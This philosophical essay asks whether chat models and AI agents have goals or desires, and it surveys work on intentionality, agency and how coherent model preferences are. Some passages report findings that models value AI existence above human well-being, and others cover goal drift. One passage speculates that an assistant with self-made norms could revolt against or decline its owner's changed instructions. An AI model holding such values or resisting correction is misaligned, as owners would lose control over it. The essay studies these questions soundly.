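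The result may only show that the probes were weak. Rajcic and Søgaard mention this possibility but doubt it because linear and non-linear probes both failed. One could check by running each network on points from both tasks. If it sorts one set well and the other badly, its weights must contain the answer, since nothing else in the network determines how it sorts a given point. If it sorts both sets equally well, its behaviour does not distinguish the tasks either, and the probes had nothing to find. Raw weights are also unusually hard to read. In a network with a hidden layer, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not what the network does. A network with ten hidden units has 10!, or about 3.6 million, such arrangements.

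Also, the networks in the experiment only sort points, and on Butlin's account a network that only classifies has no goals. Xu and Rivera, whom Rajcic and Søgaard criticise, trained their language-model classifier on the signals a network produces while it runs, not on its raw weights. Mini and colleagues went further by editing such signals in the maze network, which changed where it went. A failed probe of raw weights is therefore little evidence against either method.

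Rajcic and Søgaard accept scores as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the scores only in suitable settings. They would prefer to place agents in realistic simulations and observe features such as persistence without first defining a goal. That would avoid having to choose a utility function, and it may well be the better way to find out whether an agent does harm. But an observer who sees an agent persist must still decide what it is persisting in. The inbox assistant that checks the mail every half hour could be persisting in helping its owner or only in checking the mail.

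## What a chat model could be said to want

At least four things behind a chat window could have a goal: the trained network, the character that developers trained it to play, the single conversation, and the larger program that runs the conversation. An observer has to decide which of these she means before she can say what it keeps trying to do. People who disagree about whether ChatGPT wants anything may be thinking of different ones.

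### One prompt with two opposed aims

Suppose a user asks a chat model to write both sides of a negotiation over a second-hand bicycle, with Ana trying to get as much for it as she can and Ben trying to pay as little as he can. In the reply, Ana asks for 200 euros and mentions the new tyres. Ben offers 100 and points to the rust on the chain. They settle at 150.

The same network wrote every line for both Ana and Ben. If it had wanted a high price, it should have written Ben's part badly, or Ana's if it had wanted a low one. Any goal it has must therefore be general enough to cover both parts. The other candidates can have more specific goals.

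| Candidate | What it could be said to want here | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | At most something very general, such as producing text that fits | Until its developers retrain or retire it |
| The assistant character | To give the user the scene she asked for | As long as training and instructions keep the character in place |
| The conversation | To bring this haggle to a believable end | Until the conversation stops |
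| The larger program | Whatever its stored instructions specify, such as keeping replies short | Until somebody changes the instructions or switches it off |

Ana and Ben are also characters, but the assistant character is the one writing them.

Now suppose an online marketplace runs the same model in two conversations. In one, its instructions are to sell Ana's bicycle at a high price, and in the other, to buy it for Ben at a low price. Each conversation has a single aim, and the two aims conflict. The network still favours neither side, while the marketplace's program is designed to get a sale made.

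### Inner representations and dispositions to act

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) looks for two things that beliefs and desires seem to require: internal states that represent the world, and stable dispositions to act. It finds strong evidence of the first. One example is Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Using probes on the network's internal signals, researchers could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Othello has four possible opening moves. The researchers excluded every game that began with one of them from the training, and the network played those games just as well.

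None of this shows that Othello-GPT wanted to win. It had learned to produce legal moves, and a map of the board helps with that no matter who is ahead.

Goldstein and Levinstein look for evidence of desires in behaviour. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets any if the other player, the responder, refuses. One version of ChatGPT offered more as the proposer if it had already played the responder. Coding agents provide better evidence. They divide a large task into smaller ones, write code across several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. A natural explanation is that they want to meet the user's specification and have a plan for doing so.

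Goldstein and Levinstein still leave the question open. A user sets the agent's objective, and each session starts without memory of the last. Training, the company's instructions and the user's prompt all shape the behaviour, with no clear order of priority. The lack of memory is a problem for a conversation, which can't have a goal that outlasts it, but not for the inbox assistant's program, which keeps its standing instruction from one week to the next.

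They consider instability a more serious threat. A small change in how a user phrases a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as using different means to reach one goal.

### A single desire to play the chat game

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, readily ascribes beliefs to language models but allows them only one basic desire. He adopts Dennett's intentional stance, so he ascribes to a system whatever beliefs and desires help to predict its behaviour. When he asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, it said Paris in one trial and Berdychiv, in Ukraine, in another. After naming Berdychiv, it also said that Balzac was not in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a fan who wanted to visit the town where he married should go there. Frankish thinks one could predict these later answers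 only by ascribing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv.

Ascribing desires is harder to justify. The intentional stance requires us to ascribe the desires that a system ought to have, given its needs, and Frankish argues that a language model has no needs. It gains nothing by informing or warning anyone. But a system with no desires would have no reason to produce any output. To resolve this, he compares a language model with a chess computer, which also has no needs. The simplest motive to ascribe to a chess computer is a desire to play chess, and for a language model it is a desire to play what he calls the chat game.

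In this game, a single player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply as a cooperative partner would. The standard of cooperation is the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims, which require a speaker to be informative enough, truthful, relevant and clear. A user can change the rules for one session. If she asks for fiction, the maxim about truth no longer applies in its usual form. Frankish concludes that language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs and hardly any desires.

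This account easily explains the bicycle example. Ana's lines and Ben's are both moves in the same game, whose rules the user's request set. Frankish doesn't say that the model wants to predict the next word, because an observer could make predictions from that desire only by also ascribing to the model detailed beliefs about which words follow which. Even then, her predictions would be no better than those based on the model's design and training.

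However, the chat game may not be a simpler explanation than a desire to help. Suppose a woman types that she has taken twice the usual dose of her medicine. To predict a "cooperative" reply, an observer has to work out what would inform or warn the woman, and an observer who ascribed to the model a desire to help would reason in the same way. The argument from needs doesn't settle the matter either. A chess computer has no need to win, but its opponent predicts its moves by assuming that it is trying to win.

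Frankish ascribes more desires to people than to chatbots because what people say is connected with what they do besides talking. This separates people from chatbots fairly well, but agents with tools are a harder case, since a coding agent edits files and the inbox assistant saves drafts. The chat game includes only verbal moves, so by Frankish's standard, we may need to ascribe further desires to these agents. A desire to chat does not help predict that a coding agent will try a second repair after the first fails its tests.

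### Names that a model invents

Another argument for desires in language models starts from what their words refer to. On one view, a language model, like a library or a printing press, passes on what people have written but has no beliefs, desires or intentions. Lederman and Mahowald first defend this view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). The word "Shakespeare" on a photocopy refers to the poet because the machine copied it from something a person wrote. They argue that a language model's new sentences can similarly get their meaning from the text in its training data.

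Invented names are more difficult. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died by execution during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but if the model did the task properly, nobody had used it for him in the training data. The two researchers consider four other ways in which people could have given the name its reference:

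- People rated the model's answers during training. But models without this training could probably invent names too.
- The makers intended the model's words to refer to things. But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first team's model could refer to anything.
- The user intended the new name to refer to somebody. But a program that generates random prompts could produce the same request by chance.
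- The reader gives the name its reference. But a reader can also find words in marks that the wind has made in sand, and those marks don't refer to anything.

On a standard theory, a speaker introduces a new name by intending to use it for a particular thing. If a language model had such an intention, that would explain how a new name it produces can refer to something. Lederman and Mahowald take this as some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, although they acknowledge that one could instead deny that the name refers to anything. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a rival account, in which a chatbot's names refer because of the intentions behind its design.

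If the argument works, it gives more support for attributing intentions to the conversation than to the network, since the same model would not call Robespierre "Marion Starlight" outside the conversation that introduced the name. It gives very little support for attributing desires, because an intention to call somebody by a certain name need not serve any lasting goal.

### Role play and make-believe

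The argument also assumes that the model had settled on Robespierre when it produced the name. In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds raised a similar doubt using the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and keeps to it. A chat model may claim to have thought of one and answer questions about it, but if the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, apparently because it had not chosen one. Similarly, if someone reran the Starlight text from the words "born in the 18th century", the model might describe Marat instead.

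Shanahan and his colleagues therefore described a chat model as playing a role, with several versions of the character remaining possible until the text rules them out. On this view, when the model writes that it wants to help, the desire belongs to the character. In the guessing game, a harness could fix the choice of object by saving its name to a file before the first question. The choice would then be part of the larger program's memory, and the final answer would depend on it.

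A chatbot can do harm even if it is only playing a role. As Shanahan and his colleagues pointed out, a user who has sent real money to a chatbot playing a swindler gets little comfort from hearing that it was role play. To predict what the chatbot will do next, the user should ask what the character it is playing wants.

In February 2026 Anthropic described a similar view, which it calls the persona selection model. On this view, a network learns to simulate many characters by training on a large amount of text, and further training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. People can then often predict what a chat model will do by asking what such a character would do. Anthropic left open whether the network also has goals beyond the character's.

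According to fictionalism, the user is the one pretending. The philosopher Fintan Mallory argued in 2023 that people who talk with chatbots are taking part in make-believe, and that a chatbot's sentences have meaning only within it. Extending this view to desires would make "Ben wants a low price" true in the way that "the tree stump is a bear" is true in a children's game. Lederman and Mahowald find it unattractive to deny that the chatbot's text has meaning, because the text on a photocopy has meaning even though the photocopier has no beliefs or desires.

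Children usually decide what their bear does next, whereas Ben's next offer can surprise the user. A fictionalist can answer that props also make things true in a game that the players haven't thought of. If every stump counts as a bear, a stump behind the hedge is a bear in the game even before anyone sees it. But if the same holds for Ben, something about the network makes it true in the game that he will refuse 180 euros and accept 150. A user who predicts this from his wish for a low price has found a real pattern in Dennett's sense, even though she doesn't believe that Ben exists.

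### Quasi-desires and conversation threads

The philosopher David Chalmers says in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that chat models have at least quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if one can appropriately interpret its behaviour as showing that desire. Dennett would count this as a desire, but Chalmers is only defining a new term, so that he can use such patterns without first settling whether they are real desires. He calls quasi-desires "cheap" and grants them even to a robot vacuum cleaner that maps an apartment in order to cover it, in a passage quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025).

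Chalmers then asks which thing has the quasi-desires. The network's weights are a poor candidate because they are numbers that do nothing until a computer runs them. A particular computer is also a poor candidate, because it serves many users at once and a company can move a conversation to another machine halfway through. The company can even switch models without seeming to end the conversation. Chalmers settles on a thread, a series of processing steps that each receive the conversation so far. If one machine writes the first reply, and another receives the history and writes the second, both steps belong to the same thread.

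Congdon raises several objections. One is that ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, would have a quasi-desire to know more about its users, so "quasi-desire" hides an important difference. Another is that two models could take turns writing tokens and the text would probably still make sense, which casts doubt on whether any continuing agent is behind it. The second objection is weaker, since each model would still receive the text so far. Under Chalmers's definition, this arrangement would be one thread with very short steps.

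Congdon's strongest point is that a user can reverse a model's apparent beliefs with a single instruction to act as a villain. He suggests that "predict" may describe language models better than "believe", and "steer" better than "desire". The reversal is a serious problem for anyone who ascribes those beliefs and desires to the network. Chalmers can answer that the villain appears in a different thread. But if the user gives the instruction mid-conversation, the thread continues and its quasi-desires change within one reply.

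The bicycle example causes a similar difficulty, because a single thread contains both Ana's aim and Ben's. One can say the thread has only the quasi-desire to produce a good scene, or one can also ascribe quasi-desires to the characters. A comment on the blog pauldfr recommends assigning desires to agents "roughly individuated by the conversation" instead of looking for a single set of desires that belongs to the whole model. The word "roughly" is needed because one conversation, as here, may contain more than one such agent.

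### Testing preferences for coherence

If a network had values of its own, its choices should be consistent with one another across conversations. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this with 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They gave 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They selected pairs for how informative the answers were likely to be.

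They then fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1, another outcome has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the parrot with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time. If no assignment of numbers predicts the choices well, the preferences are not coherent in this sense.

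A simple sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of preference among three outcomes are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had firmer preferences, and that the largest had cycles in less than 1% of triples. They conclude that language models have developed value systems, and that these include some disturbing values, such as placing an AI's existence above human well-being.

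This is good evidence that the answers are not random, but it is less certain what it shows about desire. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the results. A model that always answers "A" then chooses each outcome half the time, so the method records it as indifferent when it is responding to the order. The forced choice also did not let a model answer that it had no preference. And a model can state a preference between two sentences without having to act on it, whereas a desire should also affect what a system does when it meets obstacles.

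It is also unclear whether these preferences belong to the network or to the assistant character it plays. The character could account for the coherence, because an actor who knows a part well can answer hundreds of questions consistently in that part. Researchers could test this by giving the same 500 outcomes to the same network playing a villain. If the villain's ranking were equally coherent but very different, the first ranking would belong to the character. If much of the ranking stayed the same, there would be a stronger case that the network itself has values.

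Other work in 2025 found much less stability. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell examined tests that use survey questions to compare a model's values with those of different cultures. The results varied greatly with question format. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its agreement on others, and models behaved erratically when told to answer from a particular culture's point of view. These findings are compatible with the low rate of cycles, because a model may rank outcomes consistently within each format even if its ranking changes from one format to another.

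In 2026 Alexander Hägele and colleagues studied errors on tasks instead of stated preferences. They asked whether capable models fail by pursuing a wrong goal or by acting incoherently. If a model attempts the same task many times, its average error divides into bias, which is how far off it is on average, and variance, which is how much its attempts differ from one another. They measured incoherence as

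incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose Ana's bicycle is worth 150 euros and a model estimates its value many times. If the model always answers 180, all its error is bias and its incoherence is 0. If it answers 120 half the time and 180 the other half, its average is right and its incoherence is 1. If it alternates between 150 and 210, its average is 30 too high, and the squared bias and the variance are both 900, so its incoherence is 0.5.

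In the tasks measured, errors became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. Larger models were not consistently more coherent, and in several settings they were less so. Choosing between A and B takes a single token, while a long task gives the model many opportunities to go a different way. This may partly explain why preferences look so orderly in experiments that use such choices, and failures so disorderly in experiments that use long tasks.

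### Which accounts survive the instability

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the problem of instability. One is that every session produces a different agent. The agent in a conversation about chess has the goal of winning and no interest in poetry, and the agent in a conversation about poetry has other goals. Differences between conversations then don't show that any one agent's goals are unstable. Suppose the model takes the seller's side in half of the conversations about the bicycle and answers 180, and takes the buyer's side in the other half and answers 120. Hägele's measure gives these answers an incoherence of 1, although the agent in each conversation may be pursuing its own goal consistently.

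This reply would be empty if every change in behaviour counted as a new agent. Chalmers's definition of a thread helps because it identifies a conversation by its history, not its goals, so a claim that a conversation has a particular goal can turn out to be false. Suppose a conversation is supposed to sell Ana's bicycle, and the buyer says they have only 140 euros. If the conversation has that goal, it should look for another way to raise the price, such as payment in instalments. If it simply agrees, or starts arguing for the buyer, it doesn't have the goal. The best agent in Arike and colleagues' tests of goal drift kept to its goal almost perfectly, so some conversations seem stable enough for the account to work.

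Their other reply is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the different outputs. The model may then be lying, so its outputs would be unreliable evidence of what it believes. This would restore a goal to the network or the character, but it risks explaining every output. Praising a bad poem can please the user, and so can criticising it if the user wants to improve. The hypothesis needs cases where it makes a definite prediction. For example, if a user asks for honest criticism but reacts badly each time, a model that aims to please should become kinder, while one that follows the request should not.

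Frankish's account is consistent with many of the changes, because the user's instructions set the rules of the chat game. Role play also explains why a model asked to play a villain answers differently. Neither explains why the order of two options should affect the answer. A cooperative speaker has no reason to change her answer when the parrot moves from option A to option B, and neither does a villain. Such changes count against ascribing the preference to anything, even a single conversation.

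According to Lederman and Mahowald, inconsistent answers count more heavily against a model's having beliefs and desires the more widespread they are. We don't explain people's shivers or slips of the tongue by their desires, but we still ascribe desires to them because so much else they do makes sense that way. On this view, a model that answered inconsistently on every subject would have no beliefs, but one that did so only on some subjects could still have beliefs about others. Inconsistency is an equal problem for quasi-desires, since they also require behaviour that one can interpret. It is least a problem for fictionalism, because a character in a game can be inconsistent and still be a character.

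The inbox assistant is another case where the candidates could be said to want different things. Suppose it drafts an acceptance when the colleague writes "Could we do Friday?" but not when he writes "Friday would suit me better". It would then be hard to say that the network, or the character it plays, generally wants to settle calls. The run that produced the draft may still have had that goal, for instance if it tried again after failing to save the draft the first time. The larger program keeps the instruction to report urgent mail through all of these runs, even if its maker replaces the model.

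## Whether a program's goals are its own

Suppose researchers found a stored goal behind the inbox assistant's draft, such as getting the colleague an answer. A sceptic could still object that the goal is borrowed. The owner wrote the standing instruction, the maker trained the model to be helpful, and people who answer their mail wrote much of the text it learned from. On this view, the assistant has a goal only in the sense that a shopping list does, because the goal comes from other people.

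The distinction behind this objection comes from John Searle. A thirsty woman's desire is about water regardless of what anyone else thinks, so Searle called its intentionality, or aboutness, intrinsic. The French sentence "j'ai soif" is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. When a gardener says that the lawn is thirsty, the lawn has neither kind of intentionality and only looks as if it wanted something.

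A program's goal could be like the French sentence, which gets its meaning from people, or like the lawn, which is thirsty only as a figure of speech. The owner meant something by her standing instruction, so the goal it gives the program gets its meaning from her. The wish to save her time, which she reads into the draft, may be only a figure of speech, like the lawn's thirst.

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) adds further steps to the derivation. A language model derives its intentionality from its training text, which derives its own from the people who wrote it. When the model writes a plan and then follows it, the plan is one step further removed, but we can't infer from the number of steps what the plan does once it is written.

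### Popa on human goals and responsibility

The philosopher Elena Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that human goals are part of what makes an AI system an agent. She grants such systems minimal agency because, unlike a hammer, they can pursue an outcome under changing conditions and set their own intermediate goals. But their top-level goals come from the people who designed, approved and deployed them.

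Popa's main example is a program that monitors a patient's mental health. When the evidence is unclear, it overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the patient accordingly. It errs in that direction because its designers wanted people to seek help, so the workings of the software alone do not explain the error. Popa makes the same point about imaginary artificial organisms that can reproduce. Scientists might build them that way only because it was cheaper than making each new generation themselves, in which case even the organisms' reproduction would serve a research project.

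Some philosophers think that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. When such a machine causes harm, nobody seems to be to blame, because the programmer could not foresee what it would learn and nobody controlled each step. Popa replies that the gap appears only if we look at the machine's operations and ignore its purpose. She thinks we should ask what people built it to do and which other norms it should respect. If a toy robot learns to run around the apartment and injures a child, it may have been pursuing its goal of entertaining the child, but its makers should have tested whether it did so safely. Popa concludes that AI systems cannot be morally responsible. The responsibility lies with people, and often several share it, such as the designers and the institutions that certified the product.

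It seems right that current systems aren't to blame for what they do, but I doubt this is because their goals come from someone else. A clerk who shreds evidence because her employer wants it gone got her goal from him, but we still blame her because she understood what she was doing and could have refused. If a program isn't to blame, the better explanation is that it can't understand what it is doing or can't refuse.

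Training also complicates the claim that a program's highest goals are its designers'. Langosco and colleagues rewarded their maze network for reaching the cheese, but it often headed for the top right corner instead. If reaching the corner was a goal, it was not any person's. Popa can still call this a failure by the designers' standard and use that standard to decide who should fix it. But like Butlin's standard, it does not predict where the network will go.

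### Goals with something at stake

Another objection is that nothing depends on the goal for the program itself. If the inbox assistant misses an urgent message, its owner suffers and it doesn't, whereas a bacterium that finds no food dies. In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, built an account of agency on self-maintenance, with three conditions:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A table, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to group them, whereas a cell makes the membrane that encloses it.
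- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the active source of its dealings with its surroundings. A kitten that its mother warms gets what it needs, but the mother does the acting.
- Normativity: the system regulates those dealings by a norm that it generates itself and can fail to meet. A tremor in Parkinson's disease starts in the patient's own body, but it is not an action, because it answers to no norm of hers.

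Asymmetry is the hardest of these to state exactly. A diver and a man who slips off the same cliff fall in much the same way, and gravity does most of the work for both. Barandiaran and colleagues find the difference in what happened just before the fall. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of its environment, and Q the conditions under which they affect each other, such as whether there is ground underfoot. Then

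dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

The equations for S and E are symmetrical because the change in each depends on both. The equation for p breaks the symmetry because, during some interval T, the system's own state changes one of the conditions. The diver uses her leg muscles to leave the ground and then falls, while the man who slips does nothing to start his fall.

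A living cell's chemical reactions sustain each other and would run down if separated, so the cell has to keep taking in matter and energy to exist. This gives it a norm that no observer supplied, by which sugar is good for it and poison is bad. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, argues that in self-maintaining systems goals take the place of equilibria. A bacterium can't settle into equilibrium with its surroundings, the way a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl, because it would be dead.

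The bacterium is the standard example of an agent on this account. The table also shows how the conditions apply to a thermostat and the inbox assistant.

| Condition | Thermostat | Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Inbox assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | No: people decided which parts make up the device | Yes: it produces its own parts and membrane | No: people build and maintain it |
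| Asymmetry | Arguably: it switches the heating on and off | Yes: it changes how its flagella turn | Partly: it changes its own prompt and files, but its owner set the timer |
| Normativity | No: the owner chose 20 degrees, and a cold room does the device no harm | Yes: it needs the sugar to survive | No: its instructions and training supply the standard |

Barandiaran and Almendros similarly conclude that ChatGPT fails on individuality and normativity and partly fails on asymmetry. They find it hard to say what the individual would be, since it could be the text passing through, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. On asymmetry, they compare the model to something rolling downhill from its prompt. Memory and tools let it partly escape this by "rewriting the landscape" it rolls through, as the inbox assistant does when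 it adds new mail to its own prompt.

Their evidence on normativity is weaker. They point out that a model can often find a mistake in its earlier answer when asked, but does not notice it otherwise. But they report that developers now build this kind of checking into models that reason at length. They then have to argue that the standard such a model uses to correct itself still came from training. In their terms, the model's text is "purpose-structured" because people with purposes wrote what it learned from, but nothing in the model is concerned about reaching the goal.

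Survival cannot be the only source of norms, since a hunger striker has goals that put survival at risk. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that other networks of processes that sustain each other, including habits, could qualify. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of habits that keeps itself going through action. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher remains one by struggling to write her paper well.

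Programs are harder to exclude once habits count. Agents tend to repeat what is in their own record, which Arike and colleagues linked to goal drift. This is a kind of habit, but it probably doesn't qualify, because the agent doesn't adjust how it interacts with the world in order to protect the pattern. A closer case would be an assistant that had to earn the fees for its own computing and shut down for good when the money ran out. Its work would then sustain the computer it needs in order to work. One could object that its parts would not decay, because a copy of the weights would be safe on a disk. But then having a goal would depend on how fragile a system's parts are, which seems odd.

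### Evolution and the origin of human goals

In a 1987 essay, Dennett argued that if a robot's goals are only derived from its maker's, human goals are derived too. He imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and has himself frozen in a capsule. To protect the capsule, he builds a robot around it that can find energy and avoid dangers for centuries. The robot will have to make plans he never foresaw, but all its goals derive from his wish to survive. Dennett then applied to people Richard Dawkins's description of animals as survival machines for their genes. By the same reasoning, he argued, our goals derive from natural selection, a process that has no purposes.

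A defender of Searle can answer that natural selection has no goals, so human goals cannot derive from it and must be intrinsic. But the defender then accepts that a process without purposes produced creatures with real goals. It is hard to see why having purposes would prevent engineers from producing systems with real goals too.

Dennett's reply is weaker against the self-maintenance account. Barandiaran and colleagues can agree that evolution made the bacterium, because their account depends on the bacterium's present need for sugar. The frozen man's robot might even meet their criteria if it had to repair itself and find its own fuel.

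Functionalists also look at the present, defining a mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. Barandiaran and Almendros illustrate the view with someone who reads that it will rain and infers that she should take an umbrella. A language model can make the same inference, and although it can't take an umbrella itself, it can tell her to take one. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that this view makes it difficult to deny that language models are agents. But they object that not everything a system puts out is an action, just as being blown towards a bicycle by the wind is different from reaching for it.

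The functionalist holds that a goal can be someone's own even if it came from someone else. Suppose a girl's parents make her learn the piano. At forty she practises every evening, has moved house to make room for the instrument, and would ignore her parents if they told her to stop, so playing the piano is now her own goal.

This suggests testing whether a goal persists after the person it came from gives it up. If the owner deletes her standing instruction, the inbox assistant presumably stops flagging mail at its next run. But the single-minded hospital robot still delivers the blood sample after the doctor cancels the test. Yet nobody would say the robot had made the delivery its own, since it can't take the cancellation into account. The pianist knows that her parents have lost interest and has her own reasons to continue. So the functionalist has a good case that a program can have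 a goal, but persistence alone doesn't make the goal the program's own.

### Floridi and van Lier on how much an agent needs

Luciano Floridi requires much less of an agent. He describes AI as agency without intelligence, meaning that systems such as ChatGPT can act successfully without understanding or reflecting on anything. He and Jeff Sanders had earlier identified three features of agents: they interact with their environment, operate on their own and learn from their interactions. Popa notes that having goals is not one of these features. On this view, a program could be an agent whether its goals were its own, borrowed or missing.

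Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, considers Floridi's notion of agency too broad to be useful. She quotes a definition by Floridi and Sanders that counts a system as an agent if it starts a change in its environment. They accept that this definition does not distinguish a man from an earthquake. Under it, "agent" would mean little more than "cause". The earthquake example is a weaker objection to a definition that also requires learning, because earthquakes don't learn.

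She also denies that ChatGPT acts without intelligence. A user has to write a suitable prompt and judge the answer, so the text is the joint work of a program and an intelligent person. This argument fits a chat better than it fits the inbox assistant, which wrote the draft while its owner was in a meeting, although the owner will still judge the result.

Van Lier proposes that something is an agent if things can be "up to" it, an idea she takes from the philosopher Helen Steward. An animal has to eat, but it settles when and how fast to eat and which route to take to its food. She describes this freedom within limits with Edmund Husserl's phrase "indeterminate determinability". If we know someone's character, we can roughly predict what she will do, but she can always act differently.

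It is hard to say which programs meet this threshold. Van Lier discusses laboratories in which an AI system generates hypotheses and runs experiments to test them. Such a laboratory could be called autonomous, or it could be seen as automating a routine at a higher level than before. She leaves the question open for language models too. Random sampling makes their text unpredictable within learned limits, but she asks whether they can decide anything without a prompt, or choose not to respond. An assistant with a timer does better on both questions than the chatbots of 2023, since it can start without a message from a user and can stay silent by ending a run with a code that its harness discards. But unpredictability is not enough here, just as it was not enough for initiative, because a die is also unpredictable and has no control over anything.

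### Choosing sub-goals and revising final goals

Steward's animals settle how to get food, but they did not choose to need it. Food is closer to a final goal, which a system pursues for its own sake. Taking a certain path to it is a sub-goal, which the system pursues because it serves another goal. Current AI agents routinely choose sub-goals. A coding agent that has to repair a fault may decide to write a test first, although nobody asked for one. If the fault turns out not to exist, the agent should drop the test, because it no longer serves a purpose. Popa holds that even artificial systems that set their own goals set only sub-goals, which help them achieve the goals they were designed to pursue.

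In van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's model (*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, 2024), every autonomous system starts with goals from a designer, who may be a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature. To count as an agent, a system must also develop new goals from its own history. For example, a capuchin monkey learns from other monkeys to crack food open with a stone, and may then try to crack open any object it meets.

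They judged that the language-model agents of the time did not yet qualify. The characters in a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 came closest. Each had a written personality, a memory and plans. The characters fitted the model inside the simulation, but they sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or made up events.

If the monkey cracks things open to look for food, it may only have acquired a sub-goal. It should then, as in the devaluation test, stop cracking open objects that it has learned never contain food. If it continued, it might have a new final goal, or only a habit.

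Revising a final goal is harder to make sense of. Suppose the inbox assistant can edit its standing instruction, and it replaces "tell her about anything urgent" with "keep her colleagues satisfied". If it did this because satisfied colleagues would save its owner trouble, then helping her was already the final goal, and both instructions were means to it. If it had no reason, the change was an accident, like the drift that Arike and colleagues measured. Any revision of a final goal seems to face this dilemma, because a reason for the change has to come from something the system already aims at.

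People can change their final goals. A banker who becomes a teacher usually acts on something he already cared about, but he has many final goals with no fixed ranking, and what he learns from pursuing one can change how much the others matter to him. A program could revise its goals in the same way if it stored several, let them conflict, and recorded how each conflict was resolved. Language-model agents partly meet these conditions, because their training, the company's instructions and the user's prompt can conflict. But while the model's weights stay fixed, a conflict can have a lasting effect only through stored text.

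Such a program would be a problem for Popa's view because its highest goals would no longer be the ones it was designed with, although its makers would still be responsible for building something that could abandon those goals. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would have more reason to call it an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues would have no more reason to do so if its choice of goals made no difference to its own continued existence. Searle could say that revising its goals was one more operation on symbols that mean something only to people.

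An assistant that made its own norms would also be riskier. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that language models' lack of self-made norms might be an intended safety feature, since a system that can create norms can accept other people's but can also revolt. When the owner changed her instruction, such an assistant could weigh the new one against its own goals and decline to follow it.

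## What an intention requires beyond a goal

An agent that pursues a goal doesn't intend everything it causes along the way. Suppose a delivery robot rings the bell at a flat. A man comes to the door and takes the parcel, but the bell also wakes his baby. The robot woke the baby, because the baby would have slept on if the robot hadn't rung. But the robot's goal was to hand over the parcel, and waking the baby didn't help it do that.

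The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three uses of the word. A courier may intend on Monday to deliver a parcel on Tuesday. She may ring a bell with the intention of getting somebody to the door. She may also ring it intentionally, rather than by accidentally leaning on the button. A person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. Suppose a man whose job is to pump water into a house carries on after learning that the water is poisoned. According to the encyclopedia, he poisons the people inside intentionally, although he neither intends nor wants to harm them. A courier who knew there was a sleeping baby in the house and rang anyway may likewise have woken it intentionally without intending to.

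### Reasons and causes

In Elizabeth Anscombe's test, an action is intentional if the question "Why?", meant as a request for a reason, applies to it. If asked why she is pressing the button, the courier can answer that she is ringing the bell, to get someone to the door, to hand over the parcel. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that such answers reverse the order of the agent's own reasoning, which works from the end back to the means. If asked why she woke the baby, the courier can only say that she didn't know about it or that the bell was loud, and neither is a reason for waking it.

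A robot with a means-ends planner could produce the courier's answers by reading its plan backwards, and the plan would contain no step for waking the baby. A language model could also produce them from a record of what the robot did, as could any other model with the same record. Anscombe thought that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to observe themselves. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) discusses this "non-observational knowledge" together with the "Why?" question. An explanation that an onlooker could have worked out from the record is not evidence that a system has such knowledge.

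### Settling on a plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose work underlies belief-desire-intention programs, explains intention by its role in planning. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he calls people "planning creatures", who often decide in advance what to do later, sometimes by picking one of several equally attractive options. On his account, an intention settles what to do, resists reconsideration and constrains further plans.

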